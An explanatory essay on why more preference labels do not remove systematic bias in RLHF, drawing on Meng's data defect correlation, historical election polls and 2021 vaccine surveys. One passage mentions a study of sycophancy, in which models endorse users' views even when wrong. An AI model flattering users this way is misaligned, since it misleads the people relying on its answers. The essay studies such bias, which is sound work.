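# Why more training data does not remove systematic bias from alignment feedback

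## Random error, systematic error and what alignment feedback estimates

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people want them to. For the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, much of that effort relies on feedback. People, and sometimes other AI models, compare a model's answers and record which is better, and developers then train the model toward the preferred answers. Each record is a noisy measurement of what people want. Errors that differ from record to record tend to cancel as more records are collected. But if the records share an error, perhaps because similar people made all the records or because the same trick of presentation misleads everyone, adding more records does not reduce it, and the model learns the error too.

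In statistics, random error is the part of the error that cancels out when many measurements are averaged, and systematic error, or bias, is the part that remains. A kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams too high is biased in this sense, which does not imply prejudice.

### How feedback becomes behavior

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model most of its knowledge and command of language, but the resulting model continues text rather than answering questions.

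Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it learns the format. Next, annotators, usually paid workers, read a prompt with two candidate answers and mark the one they prefer. Each preference pair becomes a training example for a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number as the answer's score. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model. Developers also use AI models as annotators,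 though the leading companies do not publish the proportion. The statistics below apply to both human and AI annotators.

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, then

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

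The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which for each pair means making $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ small.

When a single pair of answers has many labels, the fitted reward gap settles where its sigmoid equals the share of labels that favor $y$. A reward model therefore estimates many such shares at once with a single network. The target for alignment is a share that nobody observes directly, such as the share of all users who would prefer $y$ on reflection. Whether the share in the labels is close to this target depends on how the labels were produced.

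### Bias, variance and a million labels

Let $p$ be the target and $\hat p$ the estimate from one batch of labels. Write $m$ for the average of $\hat p$ over all the batches that the same process could have produced. The error of one batch then splits in two, $\hat p - p = (\hat p - m) + (m - p)$. Squaring this and averaging over batches removes the cross term, because $\hat p - m$ averages to zero, and leaves

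$$\underbrace{E\big[(\hat p - p)^2\big]}_{\text{mean squared error}} = \underbrace{(m - p)^2}_{\text{bias squared}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}_{\text{variance}}.$$

With $n$ independent labels, the variance of a share is $m(1-m)/n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows, while the bias term does not depend on $n$.

Suppose that exactly half of all users would prefer answer A to answer B, but the collection process produces a label favoring A 55% of the time. The table shows how the standard error (the square root of the variance) and the total error (the square root of the mean squared error) change as the number of labels grows. Both are in percentage points.

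| Labels | Standard error | Bias | Total error | 95% interval around an estimate of 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.97 | 5 | 7.05 | 45.2% to 64.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 5 | 5.02 | 54.0% to 56.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 5.00 | 54.9% to 55.1% |

Bias and random error are equal at about 100 labels. Total error falls by two points between 100 and 10,000 labels, and by about two hundredths of a point over the next 990,000. A simple random sample of 100 users, asked without bias, has a standard error of 5 points, so it is as accurate as the million biased labels.

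As the number of labels grows, the confidence interval becomes less likely to contain the true value. At 100 labels, a nominal 95% interval still contains the true 50% about 83% of the time, because it is wide enough to usually include it despite the bias. At 10,000 labels, it almost never does. Anyone who takes the million-label interval at face value will wrongly conclude, with high confidence, that users lean toward A.

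All of this assumes independent labels. If annotators share an employer, a schedule and instructions, their judgments may shift together, and random error then shrinks more slowly than the number of labels suggests. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) works through a case with 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The random error is then as large as that of about 48 independent annotators. The paper's claim that stress shifts annotators' preferences is a hypothesis, and its numbers are illustrative rather than measured, but the arithmetic holds regardless. It also shows that correlation makes the estimate noisier without changing its bias.

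If bias moves the share of labels favoring answer A over an equally good answer B away from 50%, the reward model learns a false gap in score. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's calculation, a shift from 50% to 53% produces a reward gap of about 0.12. By the same formula, a shift to 55% produces a gap of $\log(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.20. Policy training can then enlarge the gap's effect. Under the usual penalty for departing from the starting model, with strength λ, the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds of A over B by $e^{\text{gap}/\lambda}$. If the starting model gives the two answers equal odds and the gap is 0.20, the trained policy gives A 55% of the time when λ is 1, the same share as in the labels, and 88% of the time when λ is 0.1. The same formula applies to true gaps. A real policy chooses among many more answers and seldom reaches the ideal optimum, so the enlargement that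 occurs in practice has to be measured by experiment.

### Selection, measurement and the learner

The five points could have had several sources. Survey researchers separate errors of representation (who is in the data) from errors of measurement (what the data record about them). *TED-On* (2019) adapts this scheme to data from online platforms. Both kinds of error occur in alignment feedback.

Selection bias arises when the people, prompts or texts in the dataset differ from those outside it. Suppose half of all users prefer A, but 55% of those who give feedback do, and every label is accurate. Measurement bias arises when the recorded answer differs from the judgment it stands for. Suppose instead that every user responds, but one in ten of those who would prefer B on reflection skims the text and clicks A. Both datasets show 55% preferring A, but they need different fixes. A wider sample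 of users would correct the selection bias but not the errors from skimming. *Big data, big problems* (2021) points out that the data defect correlation, which measures how strongly being recorded is associated with the value of interest, does not capture measurement error.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators who rated the same or nearly the same material more than once. One annotator scored an identical exchange, a "Hello" and a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Taken alone, this variation is random error, and enough ratings would average it out. But in a dataset of harm ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half, and dropping the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on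 18.6% of prompts. More ratings from the same pool would reproduce this bias towards lower harm ratings.

Part of the link may come from the scale itself, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered labels would be better. They accept that pooling labels recovers the signal when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that does not bias their answers. These conditions are plausible when one answer is plainly better than the other.

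"More data" can mean several things, including repeated labels and additional annotators. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labeling error into the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the annotator and momentary lapses. Repeated labels average out lapses. Only additional annotators average out personal tendencies, and only if those tendencies point in different directions. If nearly everyone misjudges an item in the same way, adding annotators does not remove the error.

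Learner error is error that the reward model introduces beyond any already in the labels. A reward model trained on too few examples may rely on an easy cue, such as length, more than the annotators did; *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found such overreliance in trained reward models. More data or a larger model can reduce learner error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a study of why models endorse users' views even when those views are wrong, excludes it by analyzing the reward that a learner would reach with unlimited labels and capacity. A bias in that reward comes from the labels, provided the reward formula can represent them.

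Part of the learner error remains when no setting of the reward model can reproduce the rates at which annotators choose each answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example with three answers, of which A is truly best and C worst. Annotators compare B with C carefully but skim the two comparisons that involve A. Suppose B beats C 62% of the time, while A beats each of the others only about 52% of the time. Every majority is correct, but the Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, and no three scores reproduce those margins. The best-fitting scores rank B above A, even with unlimited labels. Xing looked for such inconsistent margins in about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models. The inconsistency accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, against 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is real but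 small, and pooling votes from different people and prompts could also produce it.

### Whose judgment is the target

Bias is measured relative to a target, and someone has to choose that target. The preferences of all users, paying customers and specialists can differ, and a person's first impression can differ from their view after checking the facts. Labels from physicians might be an unbiased estimate of what physicians prefer but a heavily biased estimate of what patients prefer. Collecting more labels cannot settle which group's preferences a chatbot should follow.

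Chew and colleagues compared two definitions of labeling error on 500 language-reasoning items that four annotators had labeled and later reviewed. When they counted a label as wrong if it differed from the consensus, error varied mostly between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale, against 0.30 between annotators). When they counted it as wrong if the annotator later rejected it, error varied mostly between annotators (1.19, against 0.05 between items). Four people are too few for precise figures, but the two definitions lead to opposite conclusions about the main source of error in the same dataset. Averaging everyone's preferences does not remove the need to choose a standard. Lambert notes that the impossibility theorems of social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision, rule out any method that meets every reasonable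 standard of fairness at once.

### Why the labels cannot reveal their own bias

Even with the target fixed, no method can find the five-point error from the million labels alone. Suppose that in one possible world 50% of users prefer A and the process adds five points, while in another 55% of users prefer A and the process adds no error. In both worlds, each label favors A with probability 0.55, so a dataset with $k$ votes for A out of $n$ has probability proportional to $0.55^k \times 0.45^{\,n-k}$. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1 for every possible dataset of every size, so seeing the labels doesn't change the odds a person gave the two worlds beforehand.

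*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines a preference model as identifiable if an infinite and exhaustive set of its choices contains enough information to recover the reward behind them, up to differences that do not affect behavior. When two different targets produce the same distribution of labels, the target is not identifiable, and more labels only improve the estimate of that shared distribution.

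Xing applies the argument to preference pairs. In his model the log odds of a choice equal $\eta + \beta\Delta$, where Δ is the difference in value that the annotator would see on full reflection, β is the attention the annotator pays, and η is a default leaning, for instance toward a familiar format. The labels determine only the sum, not the values of η, β and Δ. An even split may mean that two answers are equally good (Δ = 0), or that one is much worse in a way nobody noticed (β near 0). Any ranking of the answers can fit the labels exactly, given some set of default leanings. A consistent leaning toward one format is especially hard to detect because it has the same effect as adding an amount to each answer's reward based on its format. A Bradley–Terry model then fits the labels perfectly, so checking the fit does not reveal the bias.

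The same difficulty arises in inferring what people want, even from complete knowledge of their behavior. In what the alignment researcher Christiano called the "easy goal inference problem", one is given a complete table of what a person would do in every situation and must work out what the person wants. He considers the problem wide open because the table does not show which actions are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that any reward function fits a person's behavior under some account of how that person errs. Preferring simple explanations does not solve this, because someone who competently pursues a goal acts identically to someone who has the opposite goal and always chooses the worst action for achieving it, and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

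Comparisons can still be useful. If annotators see everything relevant and choose with exactly the probabilities that the formula assumes, unlimited comparisons determine the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) presents this result before it examines what happens when annotators see only part of the relevant information. Christiano likewise grants that simple assumptions about error have worked well enough in narrow domains. These successes depend on the assumption about how the labels arise, and evidence for that assumption has to come from something other than more labels of the same kind. In the example, a random sample of 1,000 users, each questioned with care, would have a standard error of 1.6 points, small enough to tell a true 50% from a true 55%.

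## The 2016 US election surveys and the formula for non-random samples

Election polls are unusual among datasets because officials later count the votes. Researchers can then compare a poll with the actual result and measure a bias they could not have detected from the answers alone.

In 1936 the *Literary Digest*, an American weekly magazine, mailed out about 10 million postcard ballots and got nearly 2.4 million back. It forecast from these that the Republican Alf Landon would beat President Franklin Roosevelt by 54% to 41%, but Roosevelt won with 61%. Textbooks usually blame the mailing list, which favored richer households because it came largely from telephone directories and car registrations. Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, checked this explanation against a May 1937 Gallup poll that had asked people whether they received a *Digest* ballot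 and whether they sent it in. Counting only votes for the two main candidates, Roosevelt had 62.5% in the election, an estimated 56.6% among people on the mailing list, and 42.9% among those who replied. By this estimate, the list caused 5.9 percentage points of the error and nonresponse caused 13.7.

The split between list error and nonresponse error is uncertain. Lusinchi reports that the political scientist Peverill Squire, working from the same Gallup poll, attributed 11 points to the list and 7 to nonresponse. The Gallup data are also poor, since 64% of the people who remembered getting a ballot said they had returned it, when the true rate was 24%. But both analyses found that the magazine would have picked the right winner if everyone on its list had replied.

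The bias was visible in the *Literary Digest*'s polls before 1936. Chance, Kerr and Palmer, in *Taking the Next Step in Exploring the Literary Digest 1936 Poll*, found that the magazine had overstated the Republican share in every state in 1928. The Republican won easily that year, so the forecast still looked good, and the editors continued to cite the size of their polls. The *Digest* also had the data to correct its 1936 forecast, because it had collected respondents' past votes. Lohr and Brick (2017), in *Roosevelt Predicted to Win*, used those votes to adjust the 1936 returns, and the forecast changed to a Roosevelt victory.

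### The formula

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for errors of this kind. Meng applied it to the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 Americans conducted around the 2016 presidential election.

In a population of $N$ people, let $G_j$ be the value of interest for person $j$, here 1 for a Trump voter and 0 for anyone else. Let $R_j$ be 1 if the dataset contains that person's answer and 0 otherwise. The dataset holds $n$ answers, so the share of the population recorded is $f = n/N$.

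Now imagine picking one person from the whole population, with equal chances for all. This is only a device for writing averages as expectations, and it assumes nothing about how the survey found its respondents. The population average is $E[G]$, the share recorded is $E[R] = f$, and the average within the dataset is $E[RG]/E[R]$. The error of the dataset's average is therefore

$$\bar G_n - \bar G_N = \frac{E[RG]}{E[R]} - E[G] = \frac{E[RG] - E[R]\,E[G]}{E[R]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,G)}{f}.$$

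A covariance equals the correlation times the two standard deviations. Because $R$ takes only the values 0 and 1, its standard deviation is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. With ρ for the correlation between $R$ and $G$, and σ for the standard deviation of $G$,

$$\bar G_n - \bar G_N = \frac{\rho\,\sqrt{f(1-f)}\;\sigma}{f} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

Here ρ is the data defect correlation, which is positive when people with high values of $G$ are more likely to end up in the data and negative when they are less likely. The middle factor depends only on how much of the population the dataset covers, and σ measures how much $G$ varies between people. Since the derivation is pure algebra, the formula holds for any dataset, however it was collected.

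In the five-point example from the previous section, a chatbot has 100 million users, half of whom prefer answer A and half answer B. If 1.1% of the users who prefer A give feedback but only 0.9% of those who prefer B do, the developer gets a million labels, 55% of which favor A. The middle factor is 9.95 when $f = 0.01$, and σ is 0.5, so a five-point error corresponds to a ρ of about 0.01, a correlation most researchers would call negligible.

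Nobody can compute ρ from the dataset alone, because $R$ equals 1 for everyone in it.

### Random sampling and the effective sample size

Squaring the formula and averaging over all the sets of $n$ people that the process might have recorded gives the mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = E[\rho^2] \times \frac{1-f}{f} \times \sigma^2.$$

For a simple random sample, the standard result is that the average is unbiased and has variance $\frac{1-f}{n}\cdot\frac{N}{N-1}\,\sigma^2$. Setting the two expressions equal and cancelling what they share leaves

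$$E[\rho^2] = \frac{1}{N-1}.$$

Even a random sample will, by luck, contain a few too many people of one kind, so ρ is not exactly zero. But random selection keeps ρ to roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is about 0.00007 for the 231.6 million Americans eligible to vote in 2016. That small value offsets the large middle factor, so the error does not depend on the population size, and a random sample of 1,000 people works about as well for a country as for a city. Without random selection, nothing keeps ρ that small.

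The effective sample size is the size $m$ of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. For a large population the variance of such a sample is close to $\sigma^2/m$, provided that $m$ is a small part of $N$. Equating this to the mean squared error above gives

$$\frac{1}{m} \approx E[\rho^2]\,\frac{1-f}{f}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{(1-f)\,\rho^2}.$$

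The last step replaces the average of ρ² with the actual value of ρ², which is safe when the dataset is large and the bias is larger than the random variation from sampling.

Meng's best-known figure comes from this expression. He guessed that all the 2016 polls together might have reached 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, or as Meng, in *Big Data and Small Surveys*, puts it, some 2,300 surveys of 1,000 respondents each. From the Cooperative Congressional Election Study he took ρ ≈ −0.005 for Trump voters. Then

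$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times \frac{1}{0.005^2} = \frac{40{,}000}{99} \approx 404.$$

A random sample of about 400 voters would have been as accurate as the 2.3 million survey responses. A small difference in response rates is enough to cause this. If 0.95% of Trump voters and 1.05% of other voters answer polls in an evenly split electorate, the polls put Trump at 47.5% instead of 50%. Someone who treated the 2.3 million responses as a random sample would calculate a margin of error below a tenth of a point, but the true value would be about 76 standard errors from their estimate. Meng uses the term "big data paradox" for the way more data can make people more confident in a wrong estimate.

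*Six Statistical Senses* (2022) describes the 400 in this comparison as randomly sampled voters "who respond fully and truthfully". Real polls seldom reach that ideal, since most people do not answer a pollster's call.

The same arithmetic applies to the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll. About 45.6 million people voted that year, so the poll's 2.4 million returns covered 5% of the electorate. Its error of 19.6 points implies a ρ of about −0.095 for Roosevelt voters, roughly twenty times the 2016 value, and an effective sample size of six.

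Coverage does help once it approaches the whole population, because $(1-f)/f$ then goes to zero. Meng compares administrative records that cover 80% of the population with a 1% random survey that has a 60% response rate. The records give the more accurate average unless their ρ is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. At 50% coverage, this limit falls to about 13 times.

### Errors across the states

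Dividing the error by the standard error of a random sample of the same size gives a simple ratio,

$$Z = \frac{\bar G_n - \bar G_N}{\text{standard error of a random sample}} = \rho\,\sqrt{N-1}.$$

Meng calls this consequence the law of large populations. Among studies with the same nonzero average ρ, the error relative to the random-sampling benchmark grows with the square root of the population size.

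Each American state is a separate population with its own official count, so the states provide a test. Meng used the unweighted answers of the 35,829 respondents whom public voter files confirmed as voters. The average ρ over the 50 states and Washington, D.C. was −0.0045 ± 0.0006 (two standard errors) for Trump voters, and the survey understated Trump's share everywhere except in Washington. For Clinton voters the average was −0.0002, indistinguishable from zero, because the survey overstated her share in Republican states and understated it in Democratic ones, and these errors largely cancelled.

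Taking logarithms of the ratio gives $\log|Z| = \log|\rho| + \tfrac12\log(N-1)$. If respondents were effectively chosen at random, $|Z|$ would not depend on the size of the state, and a line fitted to $\log|Z|$ against $\log N$ would have a slope of 0. The slope would be 0.5 if ρ were the same in every state. Meng found a slope of 0.44 for Trump (standard error 0.09) and 0.15 for Clinton (standard error 0.16). The usual 95% intervals contained Trump's true share only in Washington, Hawaii and Vermont, which have few voters and so had small samples and wide intervals.

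*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the tests on the 2024 edition of the survey, which had 60,000 respondents. The bias against Trump remained even though YouGov, the firm that recruits the respondents, had matched its panel members to the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race. The average ρ was −0.0044 among all respondents and −0.0030 among likely voters, and the slopes for Trump were again close to 0.5. Among confirmed voters, however, Trump's slope was no longer near 0.5 and Kamala Harris's was no longer near zero.

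Chooi also reports effective sample sizes by state. Texas had 4,222 respondents and an effective size of 19, while Vermont had 85 respondents and an effective size of 12. No state exceeded 27. The similarity of these effective sizes is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all correspond to a single average correlation of about 0.0044 and vary only with the share of voters recorded. The slopes are better evidence because they use each state's own error.

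### What the law of large populations assumes

The law holds only if ρ does not shrink as the population grows. Whether that is reasonable depends on what else changes. Ricottone, in *The “Law of Large Populations” Does Not Herald a Paradigm Shift*, summarizes the statistician Roderick Little's 2023 objection that ρ cannot be a universal constant and that a survey's error depends on its sample size, not the size of the population.

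The table below illustrates the disagreement with the chatbot example. People who prefer A are always 1.22 times as likely to give feedback as people who prefer B (1.1% against 0.9%, or the same ratio at other rates). Only the numbers of users and labels change. The last column gives the error as a multiple of the standard error of a random sample of the same size.

| Users | Labels | Share recorded | ρ | Error | Error ÷ random-sample standard error |
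|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 million | 1% | 0.010 | 5 points | 100 |
| 100 million | 4 million | 4% | 0.020 | 5 points | 204 |
| 400 million | 4 million | 1% | 0.010 | 5 points | 201 |
| 400 million | 1 million | 0.25% | 0.005 | 5 points | 100 |

The error is five points in every row, and the effective sample size is always about 100. If the population and the number of labels both quadruple, ρ stays the same and the ratio doubles, as Meng's law predicts for a fixed recorded share. If only the population quadruples, ρ halves and the ratio doesn't change. The ratio grows with the number of labels because more labels shrink the benchmark while the bias stays the same. As Little argues, a poll of 1,000 Californians need not be worse than a poll of 1,000 Vermonters.

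The state data do not distinguish between the two readings. In Chooi's table, the share of voters recorded ranges only from 0.023% to 0.053%, while sample sizes differ by a factor of 50 because larger states had larger samples. Missing Trump's share by a similar number of percentage points in every state would also produce a slope near 0.5. For the question of whether more data helps, the important finding is that samples of thousands of respondents were no more accurate than samples of dozens.

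The table is also relevant to the effective sample size of 400. Raising the number of labels from 1 million to 4 million by the same process doubles ρ, because the process has more chances to favor one side. Meng measured a ρ of −0.0045 in a dataset that covered about 0.026% of the people who voted, which means an error of roughly 14 points and an effective sample size of about 13. He got 400 by applying almost the same ρ to a dataset with 1% coverage, where it means an error of 2.5 points. If the extra respondents had come in through the same process as the original ones, the error would have stayed near 14 points and the effective sample size near 13.

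Published polls do better than that because pollsters weight their answers to match the electorate. Chooi cites an average of 25 polls in 2024 that put Harris ahead by 1.6 points. Trump won by 1.5, so the average missed the margin by about three points. An error of 2.5 points on one candidate's share is therefore a sensible guess for a collection of ordinary polls, but the figure of 400 is an illustration, not a measurement. Chooi's estimate that 130,000 respondents in Pennsylvania would yield an effective sample of 1,000 calls for the same caution, because it also assumes that ρ stays fixed while the survey grows fifty-fold.

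### Estimating the correlation in advance

Weighting is one way to reduce ρ after the data are collected. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review that treats Meng's formula as standard theory, notes that ρ is the only one of the three factors an analyst controls. Meng doubts that weighting can bring ρ near $1/\sqrt{N}$ in a large population, because the weights are estimates.

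Another option is to take ρ from an earlier study whose true result is known. Chooi put the average ρ from 2016 into the formula and subtracted the implied error from the raw 2024 estimates of Trump's share. The typical error fell from 13 points to 5 because the bias had barely changed in eight years. A correction based on the previous election would have removed almost none of the *Digest*'s bias in 1936. Chance and colleagues put the magazine's average overstatement of the Republican share across the states at 0.3 points in 1932 and 17.4 points in 1936.

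*Survey Statistics* (2025), a blog post on the work of the political scientist Michael Bailey, explains his proposal for estimating ρ by experiment. Pollsters assign some people at random to a questionnaire about politics and offer the others a choice between politics and sports. If the people who choose politics answer differently from the people who had no choice, willingness to respond is related to the answers. Using this difference to correct the results requires a further assumption, for example that removing the choice affects both candidates' supporters in the same way. The method therefore replaces the assumption that nonresponse is harmless with a weaker one.

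### Recorded answers and preference labels

Meng attaches a condition to the formula: the recorded values must be trustworthy. If a respondent reports an intention to vote for Clinton, that has to mean an inclination to vote for Clinton and nothing else. Write $\bar G^*_n$ for the average of the answers as recorded and $\bar G_n$ for the average of the same people's true values. The total error is then

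$$\bar G^*_n - \bar G_N = \underbrace{(\bar G^*_n - \bar G_n)}_{\text{measurement}} + \underbrace{(\bar G_n - \bar G_N)}_{\text{selection}},$$

and the formula describes only the selection part. An analyst who knows the truth and solves for ρ will get a number that mixes the two. *Big data, big problems* gives an extreme case. Half the population is vaccinated, only vaccinated people answer the survey, and half of them read the question backwards. The survey reports 50%, which is correct, and the calculated ρ is zero even though the selection could hardly be worse.

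The election surveys have this problem too. In the 2024 data, 13.2% of voters chose "Other", "Won't vote" or "Not sure", and some of them presumably later voted for Trump. Chooi checked by counting every "Not sure" as a Trump vote, which narrowed the gap but left Trump's estimated share too low across the states. Indecision therefore probably explains some of the calculated ρ, but not all of it.

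To apply the formula to preference labels, we first have to define the population. Meng allows its members to be something other than people, and the natural unit here is one user's judgment about one pair of answers to one prompt. The population might be all the judgments that a chatbot's users could make in a year. For example, $G$ could be 1 if the user would, on reflection, prefer the longer answer, while $R$ is 1 if the dataset contains a label for that judgment. A nonzero ρ then means that the judgments in the dataset favor the longer answer more or less often than those left out.

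With a population that large, $f$ is close to zero and ρ is hard to interpret alone. A five-point bias in a million labels corresponds to a ρ of 0.01 if the population contains 100 million judgments and 0.001 if it contains 10 billion, though the effective sample size is 100 in both cases. Little's version of the formula is easier to interpret here because it expresses the bias as $(1-f)$ times the gap between the average of the recorded values and the average of the unrecorded ones. When $f$ is tiny, the bias is almost equal to the gap.

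The formula also deals with one average at a time. The same labels can have a ρ near zero for which answer is more polite and a large ρ for which is more accurate. Meng left open how to define the correlation for estimates other than averages, so his result applies to the shares a reward model learns from but not directly to the scores it produces.

The formula does not account for the error in the earlier example of users who skim the text and click the wrong answer. Every user responds, so $f$ is 1 and the selection error is zero, but the labels still favor A by 55% to 45%.

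## The 2021 US vaccine surveys

In early 2021, as COVID-19 vaccines became available in the United States, several large online surveys began asking people whether they had received a dose. Health offices also counted the doses, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, published the totals. An election provides only one official count to check a poll against, but researchers could check these surveys every week or two for months, as the share of adults who had received a dose rose to about 60%.

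*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the CDC count from January to May 2021. Meng was a co-author, and the paper applies his formula to each survey.

### Three surveys and one count

The Delphi–Facebook survey was the largest, with about 250,000 responses a week. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran it with Facebook, which invited a random sample of its active users each day. For the Household Pulse survey, the Census Bureau drew households at random from its national address list, excluding the roughly 19% with no phone number or email address on file. In each wave it contacted about a million people and got about 75,000 responses. The Axios–Ipsos poll had about 1,000 respondents per wave, drawn from a standing panel that the polling firm Ipsos recruits by mail from random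 postal addresses. Ipsos gives members without internet access a tablet and a connection.

All three organizations weighted the answers so that people from underrepresented groups counted more. The participation rates in the table come from an earlier version of the paper, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021).

| | Delphi–Facebook | Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
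|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
| Invited people who took part | about 1% | 6–8% | about 50% |
| Main weighting traits | age, gender, state | age, sex, education, race, state, household size | age, gender, education, race, region, metropolitan area, income, party (some waves) |
| Overestimate in mid-May | 17 points | 14 points | 4 points |

The CDC count also had errors, because states reported some doses late. The agency's first figure for a given day typically rose by 5% to 6% over the next 40 days. Bradley and colleagues used a series that already included most of these revisions, then recalculated their results assuming it was still off by 5% or 10%. With a 5% error in either direction, the Facebook survey was still 14 to 20 points too high and Household Pulse 11 to 17, so late reporting cannot explain the gap.

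The 95% confidence intervals of the Axios–Ipsos poll contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a graph and almost never came near the CDC figure. The small Axios–Ipsos poll may also have had some bias by May, when its 4-point error was about two and a half times the standard error for a sample of that size.

*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) reports the data defect correlation for two of the surveys from February to mid-May. For the Facebook survey, it rose from 0.0045 to a peak of 0.0091, and the effective sample size fell from 50 to about 10. For Axios–Ipsos, it stayed between −0.0001 and 0.0002, close to the 0.00006 typical of a random sample from 255 million adults, and the effective sample size ranged from 138 to 980. Bradley and colleagues give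 no figures for the Household Pulse correlations, but a 14-point error when 60% of adults have had a dose is typical of a random sample of about 12 people.

A survey's bias persists as more people respond, and its share of the total error grows. Bradley and colleagues' statement that "small biases are compounded as sample size increases" is therefore wrong if taken literally. With a true rate of 60% and an expected estimate of 77%, bias accounts for 62% of the mean squared error at 10 respondents, 94% at 100 and practically all of it at 250,000.

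Small surveys can be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues checked three more online polls, with 1,000 to 30,000 respondents per wave, and the estimates from two of them did not match the CDC figure.

### Why weighting left most of the error

Weighting corrects the mix of groups in a sample, but not differences between respondents and nonrespondents within a group. Suppose half the people in every age, gender and education group are vaccinated, and that 1.2% of vaccinated people answer the survey but only 0.8% of unvaccinated people do. Respondents in every group are then 60% vaccinated, so the weighted estimate is 60% rather than the true 50%, whatever weights are used.

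The Facebook survey had both kinds of problem. It did not weight on education or race. People without a four-year degree, who were less likely to have had a dose, made up 57% of its weighted sample but 69% of adults in the census data. Its respondents also reported high uptake within each education group. This table shows the share who reported a dose in late March.

| Education | Axios–Ipsos | Household Pulse | Delphi–Facebook |
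|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 28% | 39% | 40% |
| Some college | 36% | 44% | 52% |
| Four-year college | 36% | 54% | 62% |
| Postgraduate | 56% | 67% | 73% |

Correcting the education mix in the Facebook survey would lower its estimate by about four points, but its error was already 11 points in the preceding week. Household Pulse did weight on education and race, but its estimate was still more than 10 points too high in May.

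Bradley and colleagues considered other traits that the weights left out. Political party is related to both vaccination and survey response, but neither large survey collected it, and the Census Bureau is not allowed to ask about it. People in rural areas were less likely to have had a dose and less likely to have internet at home, and neither large survey weighted on location within a state. These explanations are plausible, but the surveys lack the data to test them.

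The Axios–Ipsos data allowed two small tests. In one March wave, 21 of the 995 respondents used internet access that Ipsos had provided. Only 13% of them had received a dose, compared with 37% of the rest, and dropping them raised the overall estimate by half a point. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted the same wave using only age and gender, the traits used to weight the Facebook survey. The estimate rose by one point, to about 2 points above the CDC figure, while the Facebook survey was 11 points above it. Ipsos's recruitment method therefore seems to have mattered much more than the weights.

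*Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates of COVID-19 Vaccine* (Andridge, 2023) argues that vaccination status may have affected who responded. Someone opposed to vaccines may not want to fill in a questionnaire about the pandemic, especially one from the government. Andridge's method predicts each respondent's vaccination status from demographic traits, then compares the average prediction among respondents with the average for all adults. If the respondents' average is higher, the survey's estimate of uptake is probably too high.

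The size of the overestimate depends on a number φ, which the analyst has to assume. At φ = 0, response depends only on the demographic traits, and at φ = 1 it depends only on vaccination. If the correlation between predicted and underlying vaccination status is 0.5, a given gap in the predictions implies a gap in vaccination half as large at φ = 0, equally large at φ = 0.5 and twice as large at φ = 1, all in standard deviations. The survey data contain no information about φ, so the method gives a range. Andridge found that this range would have shown the direction of the bias in both surveys and put useful limits on its size. But the method works only if respondents differ demographically from the population, so it would not detect the bias in a survey with the right demographic mix and the wrong vaccination rate.

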